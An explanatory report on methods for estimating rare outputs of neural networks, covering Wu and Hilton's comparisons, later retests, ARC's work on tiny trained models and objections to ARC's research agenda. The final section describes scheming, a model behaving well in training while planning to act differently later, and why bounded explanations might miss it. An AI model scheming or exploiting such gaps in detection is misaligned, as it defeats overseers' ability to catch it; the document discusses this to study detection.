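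Two of the methods fit a distribution to values inside the model and extrapolate to rare events. They run the model to collect those values, so they don't work from the weights alone. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, treats the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit as Gaussian, and calculates how often the target's logit would be the highest.

The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), relies on a presumption of independence:

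1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs and record the final vector for each. Rescale these vectors so that their entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the shortest vector that would make the model output the target token, and note its direction.
3. Split every recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a part b that contains everything else.
4. Pair every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and find the fraction of pairs that produce the target token.

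The last step turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, so even an event with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times. (Sorting the values of a avoids checking every pair.) But the fraction is correct only if a and b are independent, and the rescaling just makes them uncorrelated.

The two rival methods use importance sampling. They sample more of the inputs that make the target token likely, then weight each result to correct for this bias. One uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's logit, and chooses each token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can favour combinations of tokens.

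The first of these alternatives also treats tokens as independent, but only to decide which inputs to try. The weights then correct for this choice, so a poor one makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In QLD, a false assumption of independence biases the estimate.

For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton scored each method by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve. The table gives the average loss over the eight types of input.

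| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

None of the methods was very accurate. The best loss for four layers was 1.48, which is what a method would score if all its estimates were 11 times too high. The loss for QLD corresponds to estimates 23 times too high, and the loss for the constant guess to estimates 36 times too high.

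QLD beat the constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling, at all three depths, so an independence assumption can be useful in a trained network. But QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input type (Spanish words in the one-layer model). Its advantage over the constant guess also shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four.

Importance sampling that treats tokens separately also got worse with depth, while the random walk did not. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. All the models had the same width, so the results can't show whether wider trained models are easier to estimate.

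Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

### Where the independence assumption failed

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its error fell and then levelled off above the error of importance sampling. More samples should have removed the random error, so Wu and Hilton attribute what remained to "a poor independence assumption". QLD drops only the dependence between a and b. It keeps the measured distribution of each part, including all the dependences among the entries of b.

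In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models without the fitted curves. They found that QLD tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The values of a and b that together produce the target must therefore coincide less often than independence predicts. For example, if a and b each have a suitable value on 1 input in 10,000, independence gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ that both do. If a suitable b is ten times rarer when a is suitable, the true probability is 10⁻⁹.

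Parulekar and Liu also built their own method, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It draws artificial final vectors from a fitted distribution and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then copies and varies these vectors and selects again with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep a tenth would give 10⁻⁹.

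Parulekar and Liu's fitted distribution treats the entries of the rescaled vector as independent and gives each one heavier tails than a Gaussian. When they used Gaussian tails instead, the loss during tuning was typically about five times as high. At width 512, a Gaussian was therefore a poor approximation to these trained activations for estimating rare outputs. Even with the heavier tails, some estimates were far too low, especially for strings of hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to tails that the fitted distribution did not match.

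The ranking of the methods depends on the error measure. The new method beat QLD on all three models when measured by squared error in log probability. QLD did better under Wu and Hilton's loss, because that loss penalizes underestimates more heavily and QLD tends to overestimate.

Without the fitted curves, both importance-sampling methods often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had chosen the curves using the true probabilities, so the advantage of importance sampling in the first test depends partly on information that a developer would not have.

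### Training a network on an estimate

Researchers can also train a network by using gradient descent to lower an error estimate calculated from the weights, instead of the usual training loss. Fischer and colleagues trained their small classifiers this way, estimating the error mainly from the mean and covariance of each class of input.

Their work shows that propagated covariances can contain enough information to train a working classifier. It is weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way. Training on individual examples can exploit any pattern in the data, while training on a covariance-based estimate can exploit only the patterns that covariances capture.

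Wu and colleagues tried something similar with cumulant propagation. They trained a small "student" network to imitate a random "teacher" network, a process called distillation. Both had four hidden layers, and their widths were 8 and 16. They estimated the average difference between the networks' outputs, without comparing them on sampled inputs, and used gradient descent to lower the estimate. This worked well, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of arithmetic per step.

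Wu and colleagues suggest that the method may have been less efficient because its guarantees hold for random networks and not for partly trained ones. The small widths could also have contributed. Cumulant propagation performs poorly in narrow networks even when their weights are random, and this student had only twice as many neurons per layer as hidden layers. The test doesn't separate the effects of training and width.

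### Very small trained models

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained to perform simple tasks. ARC treats an explanation of one of these models as an estimate of the model's accuracy that follows from the structure of its weights. One test of the explanation is whether this estimate is at least as accurate as one made by sampling with the same amount of computation.

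ARC has spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step:

new h = ReLU(Ah + bx).

Here h is the list of hidden activations, x is the next number, and A and b are weights. The table shows the three models that ARC analysed in most detail.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's estimate |
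|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the smallest model, ARC divided the possible pairs of numbers into six wedge-shaped regions, in each of which the output is a linear function of the two numbers. The model is always right in four of them. In the other two, it gives the numbers weights that differ by only about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only in a thin sliver containing about 1 in 13,000 inputs. This estimate is very close to the measured error rate, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same accuracy.

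ARC also has a stricter test, for full understanding. It counts the bits of surprising information that had to be checked for the explanation, plus any surprise that remains. An explanation passes if the total is no more than the bits of selection that training used to produce the model. The explanation of the smallest model takes about 40 bits. More than half of these come from the weights being nearly equal, which training probably had to select for.

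Checking the regions one by one becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter model, it looked for features instead and worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One stores the largest of the numbers before the most recent one, and others store the largest number with a different recent number left out.

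ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network. ARC also has no way yet to account for the errors in its approximations. It says an estimate that matched sampling for this model would be "a major research breakthrough".

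The handmade network shows why independence is a poor assumption here. Each of its ten main features is the largest number in the list with one position left out. Leaving out a position changes the result only if that position held the largest number, so any two of these features are equal on at least 80% of inputs. The network computes the second-largest number from the occasional differences between them, and an estimator that treated the features as independent would lose the information this computation relies on.

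These models are at the opposite extreme from a wide network of many weak heuristics. But they differ in list length as well as width, so they can't show whether a wider network trained on the same task would be easier to estimate.

### Tracking selected dependences

ARC says trained networks are difficult because "specific higher-order deviations can become much more important". A wide layer has too many fourth cumulants to store, but an estimator that drops them all could miss the few that training has made large.

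The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to give the estimator extra information, which it calls advice, about which of these deviations to track. Another algorithm would update the advice after every step of training. At the start, the weights are random and the estimator needs no advice. If each update were good enough, the estimates would stay accurate as the network learned. ARC has not yet found such an update rule and expects finding one to be much harder than handling random networks.

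Wu and colleagues describe the same idea as a division between structure and randomness, which they take from the mathematician Terence Tao. The weights would have a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a random part. The estimator would calculate the effects of the structured part and apply independence assumptions to the random part.

In the earlier example of aligned weights, the variance at width 10,000 was about 11, while the independence estimate was 1. If the advice records the direction in which the neurons rise together and how much of the weight vector lies along it, the estimator can calculate a variance of 10.1 for the structured part and 0.9 for the rest. Tracking every covariance would also give the correct variance, but advice could matter more for higher cumulants.

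One possible form of advice is a new probability distribution for the weights, structured enough that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. Such a distribution would be a compressed description of the weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC expresses a related hope, which it calls somewhat speculative, that a trained network can be treated as a random example of a more complex architecture.

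ARC doubts that the compression idea works as stated. A network could begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its own weights. The result might have a simple structure that controls everything the network does next, even if the weights look random. A compressed description of the weights could miss that structure, so the estimator might need a description of the result instead.

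ARC also conjectures that any network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that would let an estimator do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. An estimator given the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network should have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output. To stop the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

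A more practical version requires an algorithm that builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training. ARC considers doubling the total time worthwhile if it avoids a catastrophe. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on one case with trained weights, a network with a very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. In ARC's 2025 description, a polynomial in the inputs approximates the output before the final activation function. The advice given to the estimator would contain the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn alongside the weights. The advice can hold all the necessary coefficients if the hidden layer has more neurons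 than the number of sampling runs the estimator has to match.

A wider network helps here by allowing a longer explanation, which is a different benefit from making neurons more independent. The estimator still has to calculate the average from the coefficients, which involves an infinite sum. Brute force can approximate the sum if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. For less extreme widths, ARC had made progress by 2025 but did not have a complete method.

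### Objections to ARC's programme

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls the search for explanations a natural candidate for the main technical risk, because ARC had no simple intuitive reason to think it would be tractable.

One reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objected that ARC bases its whole plan on heuristic explanations without enough evidence. The reader thought the direction was highly useful, but had seen only "somewhat vague associative arguments" for making it central. The results on random networks partly answer this objection, since they show an estimator beating sampling in a precisely defined setting. They don't show that the approach extends to trained networks, which the plan requires. One defence from within ARC is that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something even if the larger plan failed, provided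 it could be applied convincingly to neural networks.

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC for just over a year. In 2025 he published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, three posts explaining why he had become sceptical. ARC recommended them to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

One of Matolcsi's objections is that an explanation of limited size might leave out scheming, which ARC hopes to detect. A scheming model behaves well during training while planning to act differently later. Scheming need not affect the model's performance in training, so an explanation that covers only what improves performance could omit it. An explanation that also covered everything irrelevant to performance would be too large. Matolcsi sees no way to make an algorithm reliably include scheming while leaving out the other things that don't affect performance.

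The same problem affects advice about which dependences to track. If a dependence matters on only one input in a billion, leaving it out barely changes an estimate of the average loss. An algorithm that picks dependences by how much they improve that estimate would probably omit it, even if that dependence led to a catastrophe.

Wu and colleagues' plans for training suggest a partial answer. A developer could give a dangerous output such a high loss that even a tiny probability of it would noticeably raise the average loss. The dependences that lead to that output would then be worth tracking. But the developer would have to define the dangerous output in advance, and scheming is hard to define in terms of a single output.

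A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC had "much clearer answers" to most of Matolcsi's questions than in 2025. The researcher called the answers much bolder, but did not know whether Matolcsi would find them more comforting.
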